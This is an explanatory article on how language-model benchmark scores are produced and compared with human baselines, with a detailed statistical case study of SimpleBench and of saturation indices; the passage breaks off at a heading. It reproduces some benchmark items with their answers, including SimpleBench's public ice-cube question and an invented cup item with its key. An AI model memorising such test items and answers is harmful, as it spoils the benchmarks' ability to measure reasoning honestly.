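# Benchmark saturation and human baselines in claims about frontier language models

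## How language models are scored and compared with people

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. Researchers measure what these models can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Each question or task is called an item. Some benchmarks consist of school mathematics, others of doctoral-level science, programming jobs or office work on a simulated desktop. Benchmark results often include a figure for people, called the human baseline, beside the models' scores. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, the best systems now meet or exceed the human baseline on several long-running benchmarks. The survey also reports that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months. A test is saturated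 when the best models all score near the top and their scores no longer show which is better.

### From a prompt to a score

In an invented test item, Ana fills a paper cup to the brim with water, pushes a pencil through the bottom, pulls it out and leaves the cup on a wire rack for an hour. She then empties the cup into a dry jug. How much water is in the jug? The options are (A) a full cup, (B) three-quarters of a cup, (C) half a cup, (D) a quarter of a cup, (E) a few drops at most and (F) two cups. The answer key, which the model does not see, lists E.

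The evaluator's software puts the question and the options into a prompt. The standard prompt for SimpleBench, a benchmark of common-sense questions that also have six options each, includes instructions to think step by step and to end with the words "Final Answer" and a letter, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page. Given our item, a model might write a paragraph about the leak and finish with "Final Answer: E". Then, in a step called answer extraction, a short program searches the text for those words, copies the letter after them and compares it with the key. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0, regardless of the reasoning in the paragraph.

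The rule a program uses to extract a model's answer can decide the score. If a model correctly ends with "so the jug stays almost dry, which is option (E)", a strict program that looks for "Final Answer" records a zero. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) lists the rules that several widely used programs apply. One of them, from OpenAI, takes the first "Answer: X" in the text, so a model that names B and then corrects itself to E is scored on B. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had one small open model answer 1,319 school mathematics problems and scored the same output under three rules. Taking the last number in each answer gave 90.37%, requiring a particular marker before the number gave 87.87%, and a looser rule that looked for set phrases or an equals sign gave 54.59%. In another experiment, Verma changed only the maximum length of an answer. The model scored 93.18% with a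 limit of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), but 0.08% with a limit of eight, which cut off nearly every answer before it reached a number.

These are extreme settings on one model. A competent evaluator would notice a score of 0.08%, but smaller distortions are harder to spot. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) compared five extraction methods on five reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and also found that the choice of method significantly affected the results. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) points out that an outsider can hardly tell a wrong answer from a wrongly formatted one without the extraction code and the raw output.

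Some evaluators compute the probability the model assigns to each option and take the most probable one as its answer. This avoids having to extract an answer from written text, but it also prevents the model from writing out its reasoning first, so the scores do not measure quite the same performance as scores from written answers.

Accuracy is the share of items that the model gets right, so 170 correct out of 200 is 85%. If each item has six options, a program that picks at random will get about one in six right. This score of 16.7%, called the chance level, indicates no ability. With four options, the chance level is 25%. A model that could solve 82% of the six-option items and guessed blindly at the rest would also score about 85%. A model can score below chance if the wrong options are attractive enough.

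Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same model can answer E on one run and D on the next. Evaluators therefore run the benchmark several times. The SimpleBench leaderboard labels its scores AVG@5, meaning the average of five runs. If a model answers the question about Ana's cup correctly in four of the five runs, that item contributes 0.8. A model that solved every item exactly once in five tries would score 20% on AVG@5, but 100% if only its best attempt at each item counted.

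The harness is the software that runs a model through a benchmark. It sets the model's prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts, and two teams that use the same benchmark rarely use the same harness. The differences may be small for a plain multiple-choice test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes four popular programs that each word the prompt for one science benchmark differently, but finds that prompts have little effect there on modern reasoning models. The harness matters more when the model must act as an agent, using tools to carry out a task in many steps. On a programming benchmark, changing only the harness made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Even a single setting can change a score substantially. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, from 64.7% to 74.0% on a test of computer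 use, because a new setting let the model see screenshots at their original resolution. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A model trained on the question about Ana's cup and its answer may reproduce the E without working anything out. NIST opened a testing programme in July 2026 that keeps its data from developers to avoid contamination, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

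### The human baseline

A human baseline is a score that represents people on the same benchmark, whether somebody measured it or only estimated it. It takes several forms:

- The average of ordinary people, as on SimpleBench, where nine non-specialists set the baseline.
- The average of experts in the subject, such as chemists on chemistry items.
- The score of the best individual.
- The combined result of a panel, which may credit people with an item as soon as one or two members have solved it.
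- An estimate of what people would score, made without testing anyone.

The choice among these baselines can decide whether a model appears to beat people. Suppose nine people answer the 200 invented items. They average 84%, and the best of them scores 95%. For each item, at least one person gets it right, so the panel as a whole scores 100%. A model that scores 90% beats the average person but loses to the best person and to the panel, even though all three human scores come from the same answer sheets. Something like this happened with ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles whose leaderboard credited people with 100%. The post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues from the makers' technical paper that the figure should be about 53%.

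Reports do not always state which form they use. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that some developers claim a result "above human average" without defining which people they mean. Under their proposed reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, developers would report the human sample, how it was recruited, the statistics, how testers elicited people's performance, and any differences from the model's test.

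Human baselines can also serve as a unit for plotting very different tests on one chart. The AI Index divides each year's best score by the human baseline, so a score of 84% against a baseline of 80% appears as 105%. However, the chart doesn't show whose performance set each baseline, so the 100% line looks equally reliable for every test.

### Why developers, the press and regulators quote scores

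Scores are popular because they are easy to produce and compare. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says automatic tests are increasingly central to how organisations compare AI systems because they offer scale and consistency.

Developers also use scores as advertising, and a human baseline lets buyers who have never heard of the benchmark understand the score. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it reported 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop computer use, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". The human figure came from *OSWorld* (2024), the paper that introduced the original test. The Next Web (2026) reported both numbers on the day of the release.

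The evidence that developers systematically inflate their models' scores is weak, at least on GPQA, a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, although they have a motive to do so. Epoch AI compared developers' claimed GPQA scores with results from its own runs and found that most agreed closely. One exception was an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which the claimed score was 65%, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the difference to different settings.

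Regulators want to know what a model can do before it does harm. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is classed as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which officials are to assess using tools that include "indicators and benchmarks". An annex to the Act lists benchmark results among the criteria for placing a model in that class by decision. According to the Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, such benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality and capabilities. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes combining many benchmarks into one measure of capability rather than trusting any single test.

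### The standard error of a score

Even a perfectly run test gives a score that depends partly on luck, because a different set of similar items would have produced a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score that unlimited data would give. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate it for language models.

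Let p be the share of items that the model would get right if the supply of items were endless. Each item then scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its average is p. Its variance is the average squared distance from p, which is p(1 − p)² from the right answers plus (1 − p)p² from the wrong ones. The sum simplifies to p(1 − p). For independent items variances add up, so the total of n items has variance np(1 − p). Accuracy is that total divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

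SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 85% on 200 items has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/200) = 0.025, or about 2.5 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, from about 80% to 90%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

If a second model scores 82% on the same benchmark, its standard error is 2.7 points. The standard error of the difference between two separate scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is 3.7 points here. The three-point gap is smaller than its standard error, and the interval around it runs from roughly −4 to +10, so the second model may well be as good as the first, or better.

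When two models have answered the same items, Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each item, which gives a more precise comparison. Models tend to do badly on the same items, and the subtraction cancels out that shared difficulty. If the correlation between the two sets of item scores is 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 3.7 to 2.6 points, but a three-point difference would still be too small to separate the models reliably.

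Answering two hundred items five times gives a less precise score than answering a thousand items once, because averaging removes only the luck within each item, not the luck in which items the benchmark contains. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from zero to one. Under his formula, five runs would remove a little over half of the variance in the score, and no number of runs could remove more than two-thirds. Related items also increase the uncertainty. When Miller accounted for many questions in one reading test sharing a passage, the test's standard error tripled.

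All this assumes that the claim is about a kind of question, of which the benchmark is a sample, but a claim can also be about the benchmark's questions alone. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model for NIST that distinguishes the two cases. NIST's *New Report* defines benchmark accuracy as performance on exactly these items, and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider population of similar items. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Since hardly anyone cares about 200 particular questions, the error in estimating generalized accuracy is normally the relevant one.

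Many published gaps between models' scores could be due to chance. Epoch AI tested one model on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, with different prompts and randomness settings. The model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

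The same arithmetic applies when comparing a model with people. If OSWorld-Verified has about as many tasks as the original OSWorld, which has 369, GPT-5.4's 75.0% and the human 72.4% each have a standard error of about 2.3 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 3.2. The model's 2.6-point lead in March 2026 was therefore no evidence that it was better than the people tested. By July, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), the best agents had passed 85% on OSWorld-Verified. That put them about four standard errors above the human score, a lead that luck in the choice of tasks does not explain.

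The formula does not account for chance in who was tested, and the human score of 72.4% would have been different with other participants. What does it mean, then, for a model to beat a human baseline? Once models do, what can still be learned from the test?

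## SimpleBench, from far below its human baseline to above it

SimpleBench is a good case for examining what it means to beat a human baseline, because its makers designed it so that people would outscore language models. People led the best model by 42 percentage points when the technical report was published in October 2024, but by September 2026 a model led them by 2.9 points. Both comparisons use the same human score of 83.7%, which came from nine people.

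### Questions with a trap in them

A small, self-funded team around Philip, who makes the YouTube channel AI Explained, created SimpleBench. In a 2024 article for Freethink, he presented it as a way to measure the size of leading models' blind spots. Models already outperformed non-specialists on most text benchmarks, according to the test's web page, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. The team set out to write questions that someone with a high-school education could answer but the best models could not.

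Tabbit, which makes an AI browser and publishes reviews of models, summarised the technical report in *SimpleBench: everyday reasoning and language traps* (2026). By its account, about 40% of the questions concern space, 10% time, 25% social sense and 25% trick wording, and a question can belong to more than one category. The team wrote all the questions by hand, and its own members and four PhD-level experts reviewed them. The report gives a total of 204 questions while Epoch AI counts 213, so the team has probably added a few since 2024. Ten are public, and the team has withheld the others to keep them out of training data.

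Clarke's *Simple Bench Public* reposts the ten public questions, and the first shows how a trap works. Beth puts four whole ice cubes into a frying pan at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, some more at the start of the third and none in the fourth. She put in an average of five cubes a minute while the pan was frying a crispy egg. How many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute? The six options include 0, 11 and 20.

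The answer is 0, and finding it takes no arithmetic, because ice melts in a pan hot enough to fry an egg. By the end of the third minute, the early cubes are gone and the last 11, after up to a minute of frying, are no longer whole. But the question looks like school algebra. Five cubes a minute over four minutes makes 20 cubes. Nine of them went in during the first two minutes and none in the fourth, which leaves 11 for the third. Anyone who works this out finds both 20 and 11 among the options and may well stop there.

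The standard prompt, which Epoch AI reproduces, gives models a small hint by telling them that they are experts at reasoning and should always "pick the most realistic answer". In the question about Beth's pan, this favours the answer that the cubes have melted over the answer that adds them up. The team also tried a longer prompt, written for this benchmark, on some models and says on its web page that scores improved slightly. According to Tabbit's summary, however, reminders about traps, real-world physics and overconfidence could materially change the scores of older models. A footnote on the leaderboard mentions the special prompt, but the individual entries do not show which prompt a model received. This omission matters little when scores are 40 points apart, but more when the gap is only three points.

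The traps can push weak models below chance. Random guessing would score 16.7% on average, with a standard error of about 2.6 points on 213 questions. On SimpleBench's leaderboard of 26 November 2025, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 10.7%, more than two standard errors below chance. The larger GPT-4o scored 17.8%, about the same as guessing and less than the older GPT-4 Turbo's 25.1%. The SimpleBench team hypothesized that OpenAI had tuned GPT-4o for mathematics and coding at the expense of broader reasoning.

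Each score on the leaderboard is an average over five runs, which doesn't show how consistent a model is. A model that scores 86.6% might answer the same 86.6% of questions correctly in every run. Or it might have an 86.6% chance on every question, in which case it would get only 49% of them right in all five runs. The technical report also defines a majority score, which counts a question as correct if at least three of the five answers are right. The consistent model would still score 86.6% on that measure, but the inconsistent one would score 98%. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found inconsistency on simple questions. The top five models got 96% to 98% of them right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently on families of four related questions.

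### Nine people and about 225 answers

For the human baseline, the team recruited nine native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, but did not control for IQ or general reasoning ability. According to Tabbit's summary, the team gave each person 25 randomly chosen questions and suggested spending about three minutes on each. The volunteers could use pen and paper. The team also told them that the questions might contain wordplay, spatial changes and social traps, a fuller warning than the one in the models' standard prompt. Their average score was 83.7%.

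None of the nine people answered the whole test. Tabbit reports that together they covered all 204 questions, while Epoch AI writes only that they answered "some of the questions". If Tabbit is right, their 225 answers covered 204 questions, so at least 183 questions had an answer from only one person.

An average of 83.7% means about 37 of the 225 answers were wrong. Some were surely slips, but others may have come from sensible people who disagreed with the answer key. With only one answer per question, we can't tell which were which. Such disagreement is common in tests of everyday judgement. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports how often participants agreed with the official answers of nine such tests, including 88% of the time for a set of simple ethical questions, 73% for detecting irony and 45% for a test of social support. SimpleBench's 83.7% is towards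 the upper end of that range, but a quarter of its questions concern social sense, so the human errors were probably not all slips.

The published figures do not fit together exactly. If nine people each answered 25 questions, 188 right answers would give an average of 83.6% and 189 would give 84.0%, so the average could not be 83.7%. The September 2026 leaderboard also listed a "highest human score" of 95.4%, which is impossible on 25 questions, since 23 right answers give 92% and 24 give 96%. Some people probably answered a few more or fewer than 25. This barely affects the average, but it makes 225 an approximate count of the answers.

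In a passage of the report that Clarke quotes, the team acknowledges the small sample, writing that they "lacked the resources to recruit enough volunteers for statistically robust human averages". Epoch AI calls the baseline provisional.

In September 2024, before the team had measured anyone's performance, Philip wrote on the site that English-speaking people, including "smart highschoolers", "can score 90%+". The team later measured a lower average, 83.7%, which does not contradict his statement about what a capable person can reach. But a reader who had taken 90% as the human baseline would have seen no model pass it by September 2026.

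### The climb from 41.7% to 86.6%

When the technical report came out, the best score was 41.7%, by o1-preview, the first OpenAI model that wrote out long working before it answered. A model that solved 30% of the questions and guessed randomly on the rest would be expected to get the same score. A year later, on the leaderboard of 26 November 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, xAI's Grok 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored between 60.0% and 62.4%. Google's new Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%, 14 points above the next model. That lead is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

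Not every new version improved on the one before. On the same leaderboard, GPT-5.1 scored 53.2%, while the earlier GPT-5 scored 56.7%. The finished version of o1 scored 40.1%, slightly below its preview. Differences of this size could be due to chance.

Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the record to 79.6% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June with 81.9%, as Mikhail Doroshenko noted in his newsletter. This was 1.8 points below the human baseline, so the claim on the SimpleBench page that people outperformed every model tested was still true.

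Models first scored above the human baseline of 83.7% in early September 2026. Tabbit's page on Claude Fable 5.1 gives the leaderboard for 8 September, with Fable 5.1 first at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro second at 86.5%. GPT-6 Astra had 83.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of faster and cheaper models, had 82.4%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was tenth with 76.7%, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro had scored less than a year earlier, when it led by 14 points.

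These September scores are second-hand, and Tabbit marks the Fable 5.1 page as unverified because its editors could not recheck the original on 20 September. According to the introduction on SimpleBench's own page, Claude Fable is the top model, with 81.9%, and people outperform every model tested. The introduction therefore does not confirm that a model has passed the human baseline, though it may be older than the September entries.

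Five runs of 213 questions produce 1,065 answers, so a tenth of a point in the September list corresponds to one answer. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra Pro were a tenth of a point apart, and GPT-6 Astra fell short of the human baseline by the same amount. If GPT-6 Astra had got one or two more answers right, three models would have been "above human level".

The list no longer covers the newest models. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and compared it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The article reports comparisons on professional assignments, legal work and coding, but none on trick questions.

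An open-ended version of the test, without the six answer options, would remove the one-in-six chance of a lucky guess. It would also remove a clue, since seeing 0 among the options for Beth's ice cubes may make someone wonder about the heat of the pan. The human baseline would not apply to this version because the nine people saw the options. To claim that a model beats people on the open-ended questions, the team would have to test people on them too.

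### Whether a lead of 2.9 points is a lead

Fable 5.1's 2.9-point lead over the human baseline is the difference between two measurements, each with its own error. In the simplest case, where all nine people are equally able and their answers are 225 independent draws, the human baseline has a standard error of √(0.837 × 0.163/225) = 0.025, or 2.5 points. The same formula gives 2.3 points for the model's score of 86.6% on 213 questions. The lead therefore has a standard error of 3.4 points, which is larger than the lead itself. The 95% interval for the lead runs from about −3.7 to +9.5 points, so people may well be better than the model.

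The nine people gave about 188 right answers out of 225. Seven more would have brought them to 195, or 86.7%, which would have erased Fable 5.1's lead and put it in second place.

Two refinements slightly strengthen the evidence for the model's lead. Averaging five runs reduces the random variation in the model's score, so its true standard error is a little below 2.3 points. People and models also answered largely the same questions, so some of the error may cancel in the difference, as it does between two models. If human and model answers had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the lead would fall from 3.4 to 2.4 points. That correlation is a generous assumption for a benchmark designed around questions that are easy for people and hard for models. Even so, the lead would be only 1.2 standard errors, well short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

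A more serious problem makes the lead look worse. People are not equally able, and a different nine might have been better or worse at this kind of puzzle. Let s be the standard deviation of ability, meaning the typical distance between one person's long-run score and the average of everybody's. If n people answer k questions each, the standard error of their average is approximately

SE = √((s² + p(1 − p)/k)/n)

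The term p(1 − p)/k is the variance in one person's score due to luck. With p = 0.837 and k = 25 it is 0.0055, so a person of average ability would typically score about 7 points above or below 83.7%. Suppose that people's abilities also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, so that s² = 0.01. The two terms then sum to 0.0155. Dividing by nine and taking the square root gives 0.041, so the baseline's standard error rises from 2.5 to 4.1 points.

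The 95% interval widens further because an evaluator would have to estimate the spread between people from only nine scores. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the standard error by 2.31 rather than 1.96. This gives an interval of plus or minus 9.6 points, from about 74% to 93%. The scores of the top ten models on the September leaderboard all fall inside it.

If each of the nine people had answered all 213 questions, the standard error would have dropped only from 4.1 to 3.4 points, because the remaining error comes from which nine people were tested.

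The 10 points are an assumption, and the best human score is little evidence of how much people differ, even though at 95.4% it is far above the average. If nine equally able people answered 25 questions each, the best of them would get about 94% on average, through luck, and in nearly half of such groups somebody would get at least 24 right. A top score of 95.4% is therefore what we would expect if everyone were equally able, though it does not rule out large differences. The nine individual scores would be better evidence.

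The table applies the same test to each record score. It divides the gap between the score and the human baseline by the gap's standard error, calculated first as if the people were equally able and then as if they differed by 10 points. A minus sign means that the human baseline was higher.

| Model | When it led | Score | Gap to 83.7% | Gap in standard errors, equal ability | Gap in standard errors, 10-point spread |
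|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | October 2024 | 41.7% | −42.0 | −10.0 | −7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | mid-2025 | 62.4% | −21.3 | −5.2 | −4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% | −7.3 | −1.9 | −1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | first half of 2026 | 79.6% | −4.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% | −1.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% | +2.9 | +0.9 | +0.6 |

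A sample of nine people was large enough in 2024. Even if their average had been off by 10 points, people would still have been far ahead of o1-preview, so the team's original claim was sound. The sample became too small only when the models got close to the baseline. On these figures, that happened in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro came within 1.9 standard errors of it. From then on, the benchmark could no longer reliably show that people were ahead. When a model passed the baseline in early September 2026, the benchmark could not yet show that people were behind.

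The same caution applies to models just below the human baseline. Tabbit concludes that Gemini 3.8 Flash, with 82.4%, "has not yet reached the average human level in this sample". This is true of the nine people who took part. Applied to people in general, it has no more support than the opposite claim about Fable 5.1, because a gap of 1.3 points is less than half a standard error.

### These 213 questions, or questions like them

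"Fable 5.1 beats people at SimpleBench" can mean that the model is more accurate than people on these 213 questions (benchmark accuracy) or on questions of this kind in general (generalized accuracy), and the two claims need different evidence.

If the claim is only about the 213 questions, the choice of those questions adds no uncertainty. If one also ignores the variation between runs, Fable 5.1's score is exact, and only the human baseline is uncertain. For the 2.9-point gap to reach 1.96 standard errors, the baseline's standard error must fall to about 1.5 points. By the formula above, this takes about 25 people with 25 questions each if all are equally able, and about 70 people if they differ by 10 points.

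This study would be inexpensive, since 70 people taking three minutes a question would need less than 90 hours in total. But it might not give a clear answer. The two numbers assume that the larger group again averages 83.7%. If the true gap is exactly 2.9 points, a study of that size would detect it only about half the time. Doubling the number of people would raise the chance to roughly four in five. If the larger group averaged 87%, the model's lead would disappear.

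Testing more people would not be enough to support the claim about questions of this kind. Even if the team knew the human average on such questions perfectly, the model's score would still come from only 213 questions, with a standard error of 2.3 points, and its lead would still be only 1.2 standard errors. Reducing that error to 1.5 points would take about 530 questions. The team would need to write more than 300 new ones by hand, each with a trap that works and an answer that reasonable people accept.

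Even then, it is unclear what larger set of questions these would be a sample of. One small team wrote them, and another team might think of traps that catch people more often or models less often. The standard error covers only the variation from drawing these questions rather than others the same team could have written.

A higher score would settle the matter with less work. With the current baseline of nine people, a model that scored about 90% would be clearly ahead of people on questions of this kind, if people are equally able. If their abilities differ by 10 points, it would need about 93%. Errors in the answer key could keep any model from scoring that high. If one question in ten has a faulty key, a model that answers all the others correctly would score about 90%.

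## What it means for a benchmark to be saturated

In early September 2026, the best score on SimpleBench was above the human baseline, 13 points short of 100% and a tenth of a point ahead of the next model's. Whether this makes the benchmark saturated depends on what one means by the word. People use it for at least four states of affairs:

- The best model has reached a human baseline.
- The best score is close to 100%.
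- The best score is close to the ceiling, which is the highest score a model can reach in practice and may be well below 100% if some items are faulty.
- The best models' scores are so close together that they no longer show which model is better.

All four can hold at once, but each can also occur without the others.

### Four states that can occur separately

A model reaches human parity when its score equals a stated human baseline. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* puts human performance on ARC-AGI-2's visual puzzles at about 53%, which left models plenty of room to improve after they passed it. According to ARC Prize's *Results* page, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 60.4% in July 2026, a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%. Both scores were above the human baseline, but they were still 32 points apart.

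Developers often call a benchmark saturated when a model scores near 100%. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". When Astra came out in September 2026, the next-best model on ARC Prize's list, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, had 35.00%, and Claude Opus 5 had 30.16%. The benchmark still clearly separated the leading models, even though one had almost reached the maximum score. Part of the gap came from the harness, but Astra was still far ahead with the standard one, scoring 62.7% according to ARC Prize's September 2026 post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By 20 November, five models from three companies had scored between 97.46% and 100%.

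A score can also be close to the ceiling but well short of 100%. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks and checks each solution with automated tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks) rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, and it would be at the ceiling even if every other model were still at 60%.

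Finally, the best models can bunch together far below the ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls this stagnation. Its example is LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions. The top five models scored around 79%, within 1.09 points of one another. A more extreme case is Surge AI's *DAYJOB* test for tax work, on which three Claude models lead with 10.8%, 9.6% and 9.2%. If each score came from 500 independent attempts, the standard error of the difference between 10.8% and 9.2% would be 1.9 points, so the order of the three could be due to chance. But the scores are far too low to suggest that models have mastered tax work.

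Stagnation can end when someone builds a better kind of model. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in conference slides also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give the example of ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in the ARC series. All four states have since come to hold for that test. Between June and November 2026, ten entries on ARC Prize's list scored exactly 98.5%, and none scored higher. The models may not all have failed the same tasks, but ten identical scores over five months suggest a ceiling at 98.5%. The human score on the leaderboard, from one person who attempted 100 of the tasks, is 98%.

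### From five scores to an index

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but far from the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. Their definition leaves out human baselines, which they consider too often missing or inconsistently measured. They also point out that models which have all passed a human baseline may still differ from one another.

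One index of saturation can be calculated by anyone from a public leaderboard. It starts with the five highest scores, written as fractions and labeled s₁ for the best model through s₅ for the fifth. Five was a compromise, since fewer scores give unstable results and more would bring in older, weaker models.

The next ingredient is the size of the test. In place of n, the number of items, the authors use an "effective" size:

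n_eff = n^α, with α = 0.5

With α = 0.5, the effective size is the square root of n, so 10,000 items count as 100. The reason for this adjustment is that the benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full n, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors, and almost any gap between models would look meaningful.

The standard error of the difference between the best and the fifth-best score then follows the familiar formula:

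SE_Δ = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/n_eff)

Dividing the gap between the two scores by this standard error gives the normalised range, R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE_Δ. A small R means that the gap is small compared with the noise. The last step turns R into a number between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−R²)

If the five scores are identical, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls to 0.37 at R = 1 and to 0.02 at R = 2. The paper labels values below 0.01 "very low", up to 0.3 "low", up to 0.7 "moderate", up to 0.9 "high", and 0.9 or above "very high".

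Most benchmarks labeled "low" saturation would still fail to separate the best model from the fifth under the paper's yes-or-no test. That test counts the top models as statistically alike if the gap is at most 1.96 standard errors, and a gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors gives an index of about 0.02.

### SimpleBench as "high" or "low"

The five best SimpleBench scores on 8 September 2026, as Tabbit recorded them, ran from 86.6% down to 81.9%. The square root of 213 is 14.6, so the index treats the benchmark as if it had about 15 questions:

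SE_Δ = √((0.866 × 0.134 + 0.819 × 0.181)/14.6) = 0.1346

R = (0.866 − 0.819)/0.1346 = 0.349

S = exp(−0.349²) = 0.89

By this calculation, saturation is "high", just short of "very high". Changing α from 0.5 to 1, so that all 213 questions count, reduces the standard error from 13.5 points to 3.5. With the same five scores, R then rises to 1.33 and the index drops to 0.17, which is "low".

Other benchmarks are similar to SimpleBench in this respect. The table lists the five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues use as illustrations, plus SimpleBench. The last column repeats the calculation using every question. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult academic questions, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

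| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Standard error, α = 0.5 (points) | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 | 10.3 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| SimpleBench | 213 | 4.7 | 13.5 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
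| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 9.3 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

The paper states that TruthfulQA's 6.7-point gap exceeds the uncertainty, but its standard error for the gap, based on the reduced test size, is 8.6 points. Counting all 817 questions would make the gap about four times the standard error.

Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their choices matter by recalculating the results for all 60 benchmarks in their study. They report the rank correlation between the original and recalculated orders of the benchmarks, where 1 means an identical order, and the number of benchmarks that kept the same label.

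| Settings compared | Rank correlation | Benchmarks with the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of top five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| α = 0 instead of 0.5 (test size ignored) | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| α = 1 instead of 0.5 (every item counted) | 0.92 | 18.3% |

The paper concludes that the index is stable, because the order of the benchmarks barely changes and most that change label move only to a neighbouring one. This reasonably supports using the index to compare saturation across kinds of benchmark, but it gives the labels themselves little support. When every item counts, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks keep their label. SimpleBench moves two steps, from "high" to "low", so calling its saturation "high" means little without the value of α.

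Correcting the standard error to count every question, as a statistician normally would, doesn't account for the gap that luck alone produces between the best and worst of five scores. If five equally good models took a test and their errors were independent, that gap would average 2.33 standard errors of a single score. On SimpleBench, where the actual gap is 4.7 points, the average gap from luck would be about 5.8 points, or about 4.1 if the models' answers have a correlation of 0.5.

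The top five models on SimpleBench could therefore be equally good, even though the benchmark's saturation counts as "low" on the index with α = 1. With the same setting, the index is only 0.14 for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems on which five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a difference of five problems.

SimpleBench meets the condition that its best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable. Whether it has saturated or stagnated depends on its ceiling. If errors in the answer key put the ceiling near 90%, the leading models are close to it, but if the key is entirely correct, they still have 13 points to gain. The five scores aren't enough to tell which is true, but checking the questions that all five models get wrong could settle it.

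### Sixty benchmarks

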